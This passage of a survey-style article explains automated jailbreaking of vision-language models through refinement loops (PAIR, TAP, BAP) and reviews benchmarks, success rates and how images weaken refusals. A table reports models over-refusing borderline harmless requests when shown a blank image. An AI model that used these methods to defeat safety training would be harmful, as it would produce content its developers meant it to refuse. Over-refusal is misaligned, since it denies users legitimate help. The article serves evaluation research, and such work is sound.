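# Iterative prompt refinement for jailbreaking vision-language models

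## Vision-language models, refusals and jailbreaks

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text as input and replies in text. Developers train these models to decline some requests, and people who test that training look for prompts that get past it. Iterative prompt refinement automates this search. An attacker model writes a prompt and sends it to the target model, whose refusals are being tested. A judge, which may be another model, a fixed rule or a person, decides whether the reply counts as a success. If it doesn't, the attacker model uses the reply to diagnose the failure and writes a new prompt. Evaluators use this cycle, called the refinement loop, to measure how well refusals hold up against someone who keeps trying after the first refusal.

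### How an image and a text become one input

Most vision-language models have three parts: an image encoder, a connector and a language model. Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Vision Language Models via Bi-Modal Adversarial Prompt*, write the whole process as

$$y = F_t(\mathcal{I}(h_v, x_t)), \qquad h_v = F_v(x_v)$$

where $x_v$ is the image, $x_t$ the text and $y$ the reply. The encoder $F_v$ turns the image into $h_v$, a set of vectors (lists of numbers) that describe what the picture contains. The language model $F_t$ also works on vectors, since it splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. The connector $\mathcal{I}$ brings the two together.

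*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes three common connector designs. The simplest is a linear projection, which multiplies each image vector by a learned matrix so that the result has the same length as a text token's vector and can sit in the same sequence. Another design uses a small set of learned queries to extract the image information relevant to the text, and always returns the same number of visual tokens. The third follows Flamingo, an early vision-language model, in adding layers inside the language model that use the image features while it processes the text.

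Images can make up a large share of the input. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open model Qwen3-VL-8B turns an image of 256 by 256 pixels into 64 visual tokens and one of 1,536 by 1,536 into 2,304, or one token for every square of 32 by 32 pixels. Visual tokens are vectors that vary continuously, whereas text tokens come from a finite vocabulary, so an image can give the language model inputs that no sequence of words would produce.

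### Training a model to refuse

Developers teach refusal after the main training run. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) names three standard methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the language model to produce replies that the second model scores highly. For a harmful request, the preferred reply is a refusal. Constitutional AI replaces much of the human comparison with a model's judgements against a written list of principles. Direct preference optimisation uses no scoring model and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

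None of these methods installs a rule. They shift probabilities, and Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, offer a simple way to write that down:

$$p = w\,p_{\text{harmful}} + (1-w)\,p_{\text{safe}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of a harmful reply. The model behaves as a mixture of a harmful mode, which has weight $w$ and gives such replies with probability $p_{\text{harmful}}$, and a safe mode, which gives them with the lower probability $p_{\text{safe}}$. Safety training lowers $w$ but never to zero, and a user's prompt can raise it again. The two modes are an abstraction, although two clusters did fit the internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B better than one, three or four. How refusal training interacts with image understanding inside a model is poorly understood, according to *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026).

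### Jailbreaks, red teaming and access

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its safety training should have made it refuse. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the judge records a success under stated rules.

Jailbreaks can be confused with adversarial examples and prompt injection. An adversarial example, in the older sense from image classification, is an input with a change too small for a person to notice that makes a model give a wrong answer, such as labelling a photograph of a cat "toaster". No one has asked the model for anything forbidden, though an attacker can use similar techniques for a jailbreak by tuning an image's pixels until a model complies with a harmful request. In prompt injection, a model follows instructions that a third party has hidden in material it processes for a user, such as a line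 on a recipe page telling an assistant to end every answer with the word "pineapple". The instruction may be harmless in itself, but the attack is against the user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures before others do. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 26 experienced red teamers wrote 726 prompts by hand, half of them text-only and half with images, and sent each one to four models, which produced 2,904 replies. In a refinement loop, models write the prompts instead, and often judge the replies too.

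An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and architecture, and can calculate how each small change to an input alters the probability of a given reply. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read the replies, like an ordinary customer of a commercial model. The attack by Ying and colleagues combines a white-box image half with a black-box text half. The image half uses the weights to calculate changes to pixel values, keeping each change within a fixed bound, while the text half needs only the target's replies. They developed the attack on open models and also tried it on commercial ones, including Gemini, whose weights they did not have.

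### The test sets

MM-SafetyBench, from Liu and colleagues, is the benchmark built for images. It covers 13 scenarios taken from the usage policies of OpenAI and Llama-2: illegal activity, hate speech, malware generation, physical harm, economic harm, fraud, pornography, political lobbying, privacy violation, legal opinion, financial advice, health consultation and government decisions. GPT-4 generated the questions, and Liu and colleagues discarded repeats and any question that GPT-4 answered precisely, which left 1,680. For each question, they extracted the key phrase and made three images: a picture generated by Stable Diffusion, the phrase in black type on a white background, and the two stacked together. This produced 5,040 question-image pairs. They also rewrote the questions so that the key phrase appears only in the image and the text refers to it. A smaller version has 168 questions.

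Eight of the scenarios contain a plainly harmful phrase, two concern political opinions, and three ask for legal, financial or medical advice. In those three, the phrase is usually innocent and the concern is that the model will give bad advice. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024) tests only eight scenarios because even text-only models did poorly on the others. *Scenes as an Attack Surface* (2026) builds a newer set of 400 image-question pairs and adopts the eight scenarios with a harmful phrase.

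AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and HarmBench contain text requests. Ying and colleagues count 521 harmful behaviours in AdvBench; they removed duplicates and sorted the rest into the MM-SafetyBench scenarios. MaliciousInstruct is a list of harmful instructions. HarmBench includes a classifier that other researchers use as a judge, and Azulay and colleagues took their requests from the benchmark. To test a vision-language model with text requests, a tester must either add an image or send the text alone.

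### What an image does to a refusal

Early evidence that images weaken refusals came from models like LLaVA-1.5, an open model that joins an image encoder to a language model. When Liu and colleagues showed it harmful questions with unrelated images, it complied in about 5% of cases for illegal activity and 2% for hate speech. Images related to the question raised those rates sharply. Over the full benchmark, the average success rate on the 7-billion-parameter version rose from 41% for the written questions to 72% with stacked images, which combine a generated picture with a typed phrase. Those averages understate the change, because the model already answered between 79% and 95% of the political and advice questions in plain text. Across the eight scenarios with a harmful phrase, the mean rose from about 11% to about 56%. It reached only 16% with the generated picture alone but 55% with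 the typed phrase alone, so the words inside the image accounted for most of the increase.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a related image activates the vision-language connection, and that developers usually train this connection on data with no safety examples. With an unrelated image, the language model and its tendency to refuse dominate. This fits mismatched generalisation, an older diagnosis from text-only models that Azulay and colleagues recall, in which a model's abilities extend to forms of input that its safety training did not cover.

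However, the benchmark moves the key phrase into an image and rewrites the question at the same time. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, point out that the new wording could account for some of the rise. They therefore left the harmful text unchanged and added an image. On HADES, a set of harmful requests paired with images, adding a blank image raised the success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B by 28 percentage points, so wording cannot be the whole explanation, at least for that model.

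Researchers disagree about what happens inside the model. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, argue that adding an image makes the model represent a harmful request as safer than it is. They trained simple classifiers to tell safe requests from unsafe ones using the internal activations of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. Accuracy reached about 90% in the middle layers when a caption replaced the image, but was about 65% with the image itself. A classifier trained on the text versions labelled about 70% of the unsafe image requests as safe. Requests whose activations moved further towards the safe side succeeded more often.

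Wei and colleagues reach a different conclusion: the model still encodes the request as harmful, but the refusal does not follow. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, their classifiers separated harmless requests, refused requests and successful jailbreaks almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers, and many of the jailbroken replies contained safety warnings. To measure the effect of the image they took the average activation of jailbroken requests, $\mu_{jail}$, and of refused ones, $\mu_{ref}$, and drew a direction from one to the other:

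$$d = \frac{\mu_{jail} - \mu_{ref}}{\lVert \mu_{jail} - \mu_{ref} \rVert}, \qquad s(x) = \left(h(x) - h(x')\right)^{\top} d$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation with the image, $h(x')$ is the activation for the same text without it, and $s(x)$ is how far the image moves the request towards the jailbroken group. Successful jailbreaks had larger values of $s$ than refused requests, and harmless inputs stayed near zero. The direction comes from outcomes on HADES, so part of the result on HADES follows from how the direction was derived. The same direction worked on MM-SafetyBench and on several other attacks, which is better evidence.

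Both accounts may be right, but about different inputs. Wei and colleagues argue that the earlier theory rests mainly on requests whose harm appears only in the image, where a model has to infer the meaning, while their own requests state the harm in writing. But both studies examine the internals of fairly old open models, and results from other models are mixed.

The clearest sign of this comes from a test in which Zhang, Feng and colleagues sent models the same text with and without a blank white image, using 100 prompts for each figure. Borderline harmless requests are harmless requests that sound dangerous.

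| Model | Refusals of borderline harmless requests, text → blank image | Success of harmful requests, text → blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% → 63% | 18% → 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12% → 46% | 6% → 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% → 34% | 11% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% → 13% | 14% → 13% |
| InternVL3-8B | 48% → 55% | 5% → 2% |
| Pixtral-12B | 4% → 2% | 48% → 81% |

On three of the four hosted models, the blank image increased refusals, mostly of legitimate questions. On Pixtral-12B it made harmful requests far more likely to succeed, and on LLaVA-1.5-7B it raised their success rate by 39 points. Company hosting does not explain the pattern, since the open Qwen3-VL-8B also refused about 29 points more of the borderline requests. Differences of a few points in the table are within the noise.

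Results are also mixed for prompts that carry a real attack. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested eight models and found that attacks succeeded 31% of the time with images and 35% with equivalent text-only prompts. GPT-4o was much safer with an image (9% against 30%), while Qwen VL Plus was less safe (47% against 31%). Azulay and colleagues disguised HarmBench requests in several ways, each in a text and an image version, and counted a request as successful if any of five attempts worked. On Claude Haiku 4.5, one disguise succeeded for 10.7% of requests as text and 40.9% as images, while on Qwen3-VL-235B the two versions succeeded about equally often. Another disguise worked better as text on all five models that had figures for both versions. Azulay and colleagues attribute this to models misreading the images, so some of the apparent safety may disappear as models get better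 at vision. An image can therefore weaken a model's refusals, but testers have to measure the effect for each model, with the wording held fixed.

The first attacks to exploit this gap used inputs prepared in advance. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues divide them into attacks that alter an image's pixels and attacks that draw or write the harmful content in the image. Azulay and colleagues say the second type is becoming less effective against frontier models. Ying and colleagues found attacks on the image alone too weak against models that process image and text together, and added a step in which a language model analyzes the reply to a failed attempt and rewrites the text prompt.

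## The refinement loop

The rewriting step that Ying and colleagues added amounts to one round of a refinement loop. To define the loop formally, let $q$ be the original request, which may include an image. In round $i$ the attacker model sends a prompt $p_i$, the target model $T$ returns a reply $y_i$, and the judge $J$ gives that reply a score $s_i$. The attacker model $A$ then writes the next prompt from the request and the history $h_i$, which holds every prompt, reply and score so far:

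$$y_i = T(p_i), \qquad s_i = J(q, y_i), \qquad p_{i+1} = A(q, h_i), \qquad h_i = (p_1, y_1, s_1, \dots, p_i, y_i, s_i)$$

The loop stops when a score reaches a threshold $\tau$ or the attacker uses up its query budget $B$. The attack on that request succeeds only in the first case. Against a vision-language model, the attacker may rewrite the text, the image or both. Later work builds on PAIR and TAP, two designs from late 2023 that handled only text.

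The judge compares the reply with the original request $q$, because after several rewrites the prompt may ask for something easier. Comparing the reply only with the latest prompt would count an answer to the easier question as a success. Each round starts a new conversation, so the target model sees only $p_i$.

The judge is also a stand-in for the true criterion for success, and the two can disagree (*Comparison requires valid measurement*, 2026). In *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026), Tan, Hsu and colleagues therefore use one judge inside the loop to steer the attacker and two independent judges afterwards to measure success.

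### Four rounds on a harmless task

Suppose the request is to write a caption of exactly twelve words for a photograph of a dog on a beach, and the target model is bad at counting words. The judge starts from 10 and subtracts a point for every word above or below twelve. A reply that isn't a caption scores 0, and the threshold is 10.

| Round | Prompt | Reply | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
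| 1 | Caption this photograph in exactly twelve words. | A brown dog runs along a wet beach with a red ball in its mouth. | 15 | 7 |
| 2 | Caption this photograph in exactly twelve words. Leave out small details. | A brown dog runs along a wet beach. | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | List twelve words that describe this photograph. | Dog, brown, beach, wet, sand, ball, red, running, waves, sky, fur, paws. | 12 | 0 |
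| 4 | Write a one-sentence caption that mentions the dog, the ball and the beach. Count the words as you draft, stop at twelve, and give only the sentence. | A brown dog carries a red ball along the wet, sandy beach. | 12 | 10 |

The round 1 caption is too long because it describes too much, so the attacker model's next prompt calls for less detail. The target model's new caption is four words too short. The round 3 prompt specifies a list, which fixes the word count, but the output is no longer a caption. The round 4 prompt returns to a sentence, specifies what it should mention, and instructs the target model to count words while drafting.

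The attacker needs the text of the replies as well as the scores. A caption of nine words and one of fifteen could both score 7, so the attacker couldn't tell from the score alone whether to ask for more or less. The judge needs both of its criteria, because a judge that only counted words would have stopped the loop at round 3 and recorded a success. The attacker also needs the history to write round 4. From round 3 alone it could learn that a list was wrong, but rounds 1 and 2 showed that the caption was too long with the ball described in full and too short without it. An attacker that discarded every attempt that failed to raise the score would have lost round 2, which was useful even though it scored lower than round 1.

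### PAIR: many short threads

*Active Attacks* (2025) traces the idea of automating parts of this process to work from 2022 that paired an attacker language model with a safety classifier in a cycle of generation and evaluation. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a refinement loop called PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). The attacker is a chat model whose conversation contains its earlier prompts, the target's replies and the judge's scores. Before each new prompt, it writes a short assessment of the last attempt and what to change.

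A single thread of this kind runs for at most $K$ rounds. PAIR runs $N$ threads in parallel, each with its own history, so it sends at most $N \times K$ queries per request. Chao and colleagues chose 30 threads of 3 rounds, or at most 90 queries. When they tried longer threads, jailbreaks were most likely to appear in the first or second query, with diminishing returns after that. Beyond 50 rounds, performance fell because the attacker got stuck repeating itself.

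The attacker writes its first prompt before it has read any reply, so feedback can only help from round 2 onwards. A success in round 1 is evidence for the attacker's strategy instructions and for the value of trying thirty times, not for refinement.

The July 2024 revision of the paper reports results on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. Mixtral, an open model, was the attacker and Llama Guard, a safety classifier, was the judge. PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests against Vicuna-13B, 73% against Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4, but only 4% against Llama-2-7B and 3% and 0% against two early Claude models. Successful attacks took an average of 10 queries against Vicuna and about 24 against GPT-4. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the figures are of historical interest.

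### TAP: a tree with pruning

Two months after PAIR, *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) replaced the separate threads with a branching tree. Its method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), keeps several prompts at once, each with its own history. In every round, the attacker model writes $b$ new versions of each surviving prompt. An evaluator model checks whether each version still makes the original request and discards those that don't before they are sent to the target model. In the captioning example, this check should have caught the prompt for a list.

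The remaining prompts go to the target, and the evaluator scores the replies from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search. Otherwise TAP keeps the $w$ highest-scoring prompts and starts another round, up to $d$ rounds in total. Mehrotra and colleagues used $b=4$, $w=10$ and $d=10$, which allows at most $4 \times 10 \times 10 = 400$ queries. PAIR's single thread is the special case with $b=1$ and no pruning.

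They tested both methods on 50 requests from AdvBench, with Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the judge. The October 2024 revision of the paper gives these results, with the mean number of queries per request in brackets:

| Target model | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 94% (14.7) | 98% (11.8) |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% (60.0) | 4% (66.4) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% (37.7) | 76% (23.1) |
| GPT-4 | 60% (39.6) | 90% (28.8) |
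| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% (47.1) | 84% (22.5) |
| GPT-4o | 78% (40.3) | 94% (16.2) |
| PaLM-2 | 86% (27.6) | 98% (16.2) |
| Gemini Pro | 81% (11.3) | 96% (12.4) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% (55.0) | 60% (116.2) |

TAP had the higher success rate on every target and sent fewer queries on most of them. It was also ahead when Tan and colleagues re-ran both methods in 2026 with ten queries per request. But the original comparison gave the two methods different query limits. PAIR averaged exactly 60 queries on Llama-2, where it never succeeded, which implies a limit of 60, while TAP could send up to 400. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP averaged nearly twice PAIR's apparent limit, so some of its lead there may come from a longer search.

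The size of the lead also depends on the judge. Mehrotra and colleagues labelled the replies by hand as well, without knowing which method had produced them, and found that GPT-4 had accepted 13% of the replies it should have rejected. On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP led by 40 points when GPT-4 judged the replies and by 18 points when the researchers did.

Query counts from different papers may not be comparable either. Chao and colleagues reported a 62% success rate for PAIR against GPT-4 on the same 50 requests, with an average of 16.6 queries per success. Mehrotra and colleagues got a similar success rate from PAIR, 60%, but counted an average of 39.6 queries. They believe the counts differ because the earlier paper averaged over successful attacks only, while their own average includes failures. Their figure is the better guide to how many queries a tester would use on a new set of requests.

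Mehrotra and colleagues tested the effects of branching and pruning by removing each in turn, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Without branching, the success rate fell from 84% to 48%, even though they ran this version 40 times per request and counted a success if any run worked. PAIR succeeded on 44%, two fewer of the 50 requests. Without the check for off-topic prompts, the success rate was 72% and the mean number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. Branching therefore accounts for most of TAP's advantage over PAIR on this target, and the check mainly saves queries. The check may also raise the success rate a little, since off-topic prompts can otherwise displace every useful prompt from the ten kept each round.

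### What the attacker, judge and history contribute

A larger model isn't always a better attacker. Chao and colleagues ran PAIR against Vicuna with three attacker models. Mixtral succeeded on 88% of requests and Vicuna itself on 78%. GPT-3.5, which they list as the largest of the three, succeeded on only 69% and needed almost three times as many queries per success as Mixtral. They suggest that GPT-3.5's own safety training held it back and that it had more trouble producing prompts in the required format.

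The judge's mistakes affect the search as well as the final count. If it accepts a failed reply, the loop stops with a prompt that doesn't work. If it rejects a successful one, the attacker abandons a working prompt and uses more queries to look for another. Chao and colleagues compared several judges with the majority view of three experts on 100 prompt-reply pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 88% of pairs but accepted 16% of the failures. Llama Guard agreed on 76% and accepted only 7% of the failures, but it missed 47% of the jailbreaks. They chose Llama Guard because they preferred to undercount jailbreaks, so some of PAIR's threads probably continued after a success.

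History can both help and hurt the attacker. Mehrotra and colleagues found that most of the prompts PAIR wrote were off-topic, and that an off-topic prompt made the next one up to 50% more likely to be off-topic too. An empty history causes a different problem. PAIR's threads all start from the same point, and many of their first prompts followed nearly identical strategies.

*Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for memory. Its attacker keeps a short summary of what it has tried, including which attempts failed and why, and in the ablations most of the method's gains come from remembering those failures. The two findings are compatible if recording the reasons for failure helps. A language model given only a transcript of bad prompts may imitate them, while notes on why they failed may help it avoid the same mistakes. Neither paper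 tests this explanation directly.

Novikova and colleagues also found that the judge's score worked as a rough threshold but measured progress poorly. When the attacker had to beat its previous best score on every turn, attacks stalled near the top of the scale.

### How the loop differs from other searches

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a four-step optimisation loop that covers gradient methods, reinforcement learning, search algorithms and human red teamers. The refinement loop is narrower. A model uses the target's replies to rewrite a prompt in ordinary language.

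Gradient search needs white-box access. GCG, the best-known example for text, uses the target's weights to find token changes that would make a harmful reply more likely, then tries them in large batches. In Chao and colleagues' experiments, GCG used about 256,000 queries per request, while PAIR used at most 90. GCG's strings often have no natural meaning, which makes them easy for a filter to detect, while a refinement loop produces readable prompts.

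Using the model's weights can be worth the effort. GCG succeeded on 54% of the AdvBench requests against Llama-2-7B, compared with 4% for TAP. But on JailbreakBench, with Llama Guard as the judge, GCG succeeded only 2% of the time against the same model, so its advantage depends heavily on the test.

Resampling means sending the same prompt again in the hope of a different reply. Language models usually pick each token at random from a set of likely ones, so a request that fails once may succeed later. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a 50% success rate from repeating unchanged requests, as scored by a model judge. Resampling can't explain much of PAIR's or TAP's results, because both teams turned off the target model's randomness where they could.

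A closer baseline for refinement is an attacker that writes many new prompts without reading the replies. *Red-TTT* (2026) treats independent sampling, iterative refinement and tree search as different ways to use the same $N$ queries. This comparison is fair because refinement has to beat $N$ independent rewrites to show that the feedback was useful.

In a multi-turn attack, the attacker exploits the earlier turns, which stay in the target's context. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that prompts which look benign on their own can work as attacks inside a dialogue. Multiple turns also give the attacker more to decide, including how to use earlier replies, when to retry and when to change direction. *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that one multi-turn method may beat another simply because it has a larger search budget.

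Whether an attack is multi-turn depends on whether the target is given the conversation history, not on the number of queries. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) allows PAIR up to five queries but classes it as a single-turn attack because the target isn't given the history. A practical test is to paste the successful prompt into a new conversation. A prompt from PAIR should work about as well there, but the last message of a multi-turn attack may make no sense without the earlier messages.

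Novikova and colleagues' method runs a refinement loop within each turn of a multi-turn attack. The attacker holds a conversation with the target, and when a turn fails to raise the judge's score, the attacker deletes that exchange and tries again. This is possible because a program that calls a model through an API usually sends the whole conversation each time and can leave parts out. Deleted attempts still count towards a limit of 20 queries.

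Developers use much the same procedure to improve prompts for useful work. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that PAIR resembles an iterative version of Automatic Prompt Engineer, an earlier system that generates and selects prompts. *GEPA* (2025) has a language model reflect in words on records of past attempts, then revise the prompt. On the open model Qwen3 8B, it beat a reinforcement learning method by 6% on average across six tasks, with as little as one thirty-fifth of the attempts. *Multimodal Prompt Optimization* (2025) extends the search to prompts that combine text with images or other inputs.

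A jailbreak prompt needs to succeed only once, on one request, against a model trained to refuse, so a single lucky reply or judging error can end the refinement loop with a recorded success. Such errors have little effect when a developer refines a prompt for sorting customer emails, because that prompt has to work on thousands of emails and is normally judged by its average performance over many examples.

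### Hard cases

In a refinement loop, the attacker rewrites a prompt after seeing the reply to an earlier one. The shortest loop has two rounds: the attacker sends the plain request, reads the refusal and rewrites once. A single prompt rewritten before any reply doesn't count, so PAIR with 30 threads of one round each would send 30 rewritten prompts and refine none of them.

Rewriting that never uses the target's replies also falls outside the definition. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier approach that builds the attacker's instructions from random combinations of crowdsourced text. This is sampling, because the target's replies don't affect the next combination. The paper's own method uses reinforcement learning to favour combinations that have worked. It uses feedback to improve the attacker's instructions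 across many requests, whereas a refinement loop improves the prompt for a single request.

*Red-TTT* is harder to classify. Its attacker works on one request at a time, and between rounds the method uses the scores to update a small set of weights added to the attacker model. In the formal definition, $A$ is fixed and only the history grows, but here $A$ changes too. The method is still a refinement loop in a broad sense, because the results of one round shape the prompts in the next. However, part of what the attacker has learned is now in its weights, where a tester can't read it.

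The definition doesn't require every part of the prompt to change, so an attack that rewrites only the text and keeps the image fixed is also a refinement loop. A person can do the rewriting or the judging. The attacker can also receive only the score, because the score depends on the reply. It then has to find out by trial and error what it could have seen immediately in the reply, such as whether a caption was too long or too short.

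## Feedback and reasoning in the rewriting step

To improve a failed prompt, an attacker model needs some idea of what went wrong. The judge may return only a pass or fail, a score on a scale, or diagnostic feedback, which gives a reason for the failure. The attacker can also try to infer the reason from the target's reply. Recent attacks that use diagnosis succeed more often than older attacks, but most also differ from them in several other ways, so it is hard to tell how much the diagnosis contributed.

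### What each kind of feedback reveals

A refinement loop stops at its first success, so an attacker with pass-or-fail feedback has only failed prompts to learn from. The feedback doesn't show which of them came closer to succeeding. The attacker can avoid repeating them, but it has no reason to prefer one change over another.

A score lets the attacker compare attempts. If a rewrite raises the score from 3 to 5, something in the rewrite probably helped. But this takes at least two attempts, and if the rewrite changed the wording, length and order at once, the attacker still doesn't know which change mattered. A diagnosis can identify what to change after a single attempt.

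Some diagnoses are more useful than others. Nie, Kolobov and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers*, distinguish directional feedback, such as a complaint that a coffee is too hot, from non-directional feedback, such as a complaint that its temperature is wrong. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ten attempts to find the lowest point of a function of two numbers without showing them the formula. One of the four functions they used was the Booth function:

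$$J(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 + 2x_2 - 7)^2 + (2x_1 + x_2 - 5)^2$$

The function's lowest value is 0, at (1, 3). Guesses of (1, 1) and (3, 3) both score 20 (16 + 4 and 4 + 16), but they need opposite corrections. In the experiment, non-directional feedback named the number that most needed to change, which is the second number at (1, 1) and the first at (3, 3). Directional feedback gave the function's slope for each number, which shows that both should go up from (1, 1) and down from (3, 3).

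With only scores, GPT-3.5 often failed to find the lowest point, while GPT-4 got closer by using the history of its guesses. Both did better with directional feedback. Nie and colleagues also had the model write its own advice from past guesses and scores. This worked less well than real directional feedback but clearly better than scores alone, so a model can partly make up for missing feedback by reasoning about its earlier attempts. These experiments date from 2023, and current models may use scores more effectively.

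Theory also supports the value of explanations. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) proves that learning from feedback in words can be exponentially more efficient than learning from reward alone, though only in certain environments. For example, finding a whole number between 1 and 10,000 may take thousands of guesses with pass-or-fail feedback, but needs at most 14 if each guess is answered with "higher" or "lower".

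However, a score can be better than a hint. If the score were the exact distance to the hidden number, a first guess of 1 would reveal the number. The usefulness of a score depends on how well it measures the remaining distance, and the study of remembered refusals below found that scores from jailbreak judges measure it poorly.

In most refinement loops, the attacker sees the target's reply as well as the judge's verdict, so it can try to diagnose a failure even when the judge only returns pass or fail. The target may have refused outright, answered a harmless version of the question, or attempted an answer but stayed vague, and each of these calls for a different rewrite. However, a one-line refusal contains little information, and the reason a model gives for refusing may not be what caused the refusal. The attacker's diagnosis is therefore a hypothesis, which it tests in the next round.

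### Two meanings of reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Jailbreak papers use the term for two different techniques.

The attacker model can reason about why a prompt failed before writing a new one. For example, it might note that a caption was three words too long because it mentioned the ball. The target receives only the finished prompt, not these notes. A prompt can also be written to steer the target's own reasoning. The successful captioning prompt in the previous section did this by telling the target to count words while drafting.

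*TVChain* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the second technique, combining a series of images with text that directs how the target reasons about them. The researchers tested this design on eleven vision-language models, four of them commercial. It doesn't need a refinement loop, because an attacker can prepare the images and text before seeing any reply.

A guard model that screens prompts receives any layout meant to steer the target, but not the attacker's private reasoning. When an evaluator removes that reasoning, the search proceeds differently, while removing the layout changes the prompt itself. An attacker can also use its reasoning to design the layout. If an experiment adds both at once, evaluators can't tell which one helped.

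### BAP: a fixed image and rewritten text

Ying and colleagues' Bi-Modal Adversarial Prompt (BAP) attack was an early test of attacker reasoning against vision-language models. They released it in 2024 and published a journal version in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in 2025. Its main targets were LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, open models that are now several generations old.

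BAP first uses the target model's weights to adjust an image's pixels so that the model tends to comply. Ying and colleagues leave the text blank during this step, so the image isn't tied to any particular request. They then keep the image fixed for the rest of the attack.

The text starts as the plain request. ChatGPT judges the reply and returns 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. After a failure, ChatGPT receives the original request, the latest prompt and the latest reply. It reasons step by step about why the attempt failed and writes a new prompt:

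$$p_{i+1} = M(q, p_i, y_i)$$

Here $M$ is ChatGPT with its instructions, $q$ is the request, $p_i$ is the latest prompt and $y_i$ is the reply. The loop runs for up to five rounds, and successes after that don't count. In the general definition the attacker has the whole history, but here it has only the last round, so it can't compare two earlier attempts. Feedback from round 1 can influence round 3 only if the latest prompt still reflects it.

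ChatGPT's double role is a weakness because, if it misunderstands the request, both the prompt and the verdict could be affected. To guard against this, three volunteers checked the replies without seeing the prompts that produced them.

The table below shows average success rates over the 13 scenarios of MM-SafetyBench, with AdvBench requests added. The middle column shows a fixed attack that pairs each request with a related picture and a typed phrase.

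| Target model | No attack | Related image with typed phrase | BAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 37.41% | 47.76% | 68.17% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 42.82% | 69.21% | 79.48% |
| InstructBLIP | 37.99% | 63.95% | 67.52% |

The no-attack rates are high because the models already answered most requests in five of the scenarios. BAP added about 31 points on MiniGPT-4. On InstructBLIP, however, it was less than four points ahead of the fixed images, which involve no refinement.

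Ying and colleagues claim that BAP leads other attacks by an average of 29 points. That figure appears to include tests in which the other attacks were limited to an image prepared for a different scenario. When the other attacks were tested with images made for the right scenario, BAP's average lead was about 15 points.

BAP was less effective against commercial models. In the 2024 version, Ying and colleagues tried 50 requests on each of Gemini, ChatGLM, Qwen and ERNIE Bot. The success rate was 22.5 points lower on average than when they transferred prompts between open models. They suggest that commercial services may have additional protections.

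### What BAP's ablations show

Ying and colleagues ran ablations, in which they removed or replaced one part of their attack to see what it contributed. Most of these tests used MiniGPT-4 and three of the scenarios. Sending the plain request instead of the rewritten text lowered the success rate by up to 49.5 points. Replacing the tuned image with an ordinary panda photo also lowered it, so both the text and the image contributed.

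They also tried other images on two topics, with ten requests for each. A white image, random noise and the panda all did worse than the tuned image. An ordinary picture related to the request succeeded on five of the ten requests for one topic. That sample is too small to give a precise rate, but the result suggests that some of an image's benefit comes from its subject.

The success rate rose most at the first rewrite, kept rising more slowly, and levelled off after about five. Blind rewriting, which uses no feedback from earlier attempts, would produce much the same curve, so the curve alone does not show that the attacker learns from its mistakes. If every rewrite had a 50% chance of success regardless of earlier attempts, the cumulative success rate would be 50% after one rewrite, 75% after two, 88% after three and 97% after five. The gains shrink because fewer requests are left. In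 practice they would shrink faster, because the remaining requests are the harder ones.

The first rewrite also differs from the later ones because it replaces a plain request with a prompt written to get past a refusal. An attacker could make a large part of that change without reading the model's reply. To measure how much the replies help, an evaluator would have to compare BAP with the same number of rewrites made without seeing them.

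Randomness in the target's replies probably contributed too. Ying and colleagues left each target at its default temperature, the setting that controls how much its replies vary. The success rate generally rose with temperature up to a point, about 0.6 for MiniGPT-4. Each new round therefore gave the attack another chance to succeed, even if the rewritten prompt was no better.

The experiment that bears most directly on reasoning compared four ways of producing the text:

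1. sending the plain request
2. having a language model rephrase it with synonyms
3. rewriting it with an instruction template that doesn't ask for chain-of-thought
4. rewriting it with BAP's full chain-of-thought template.

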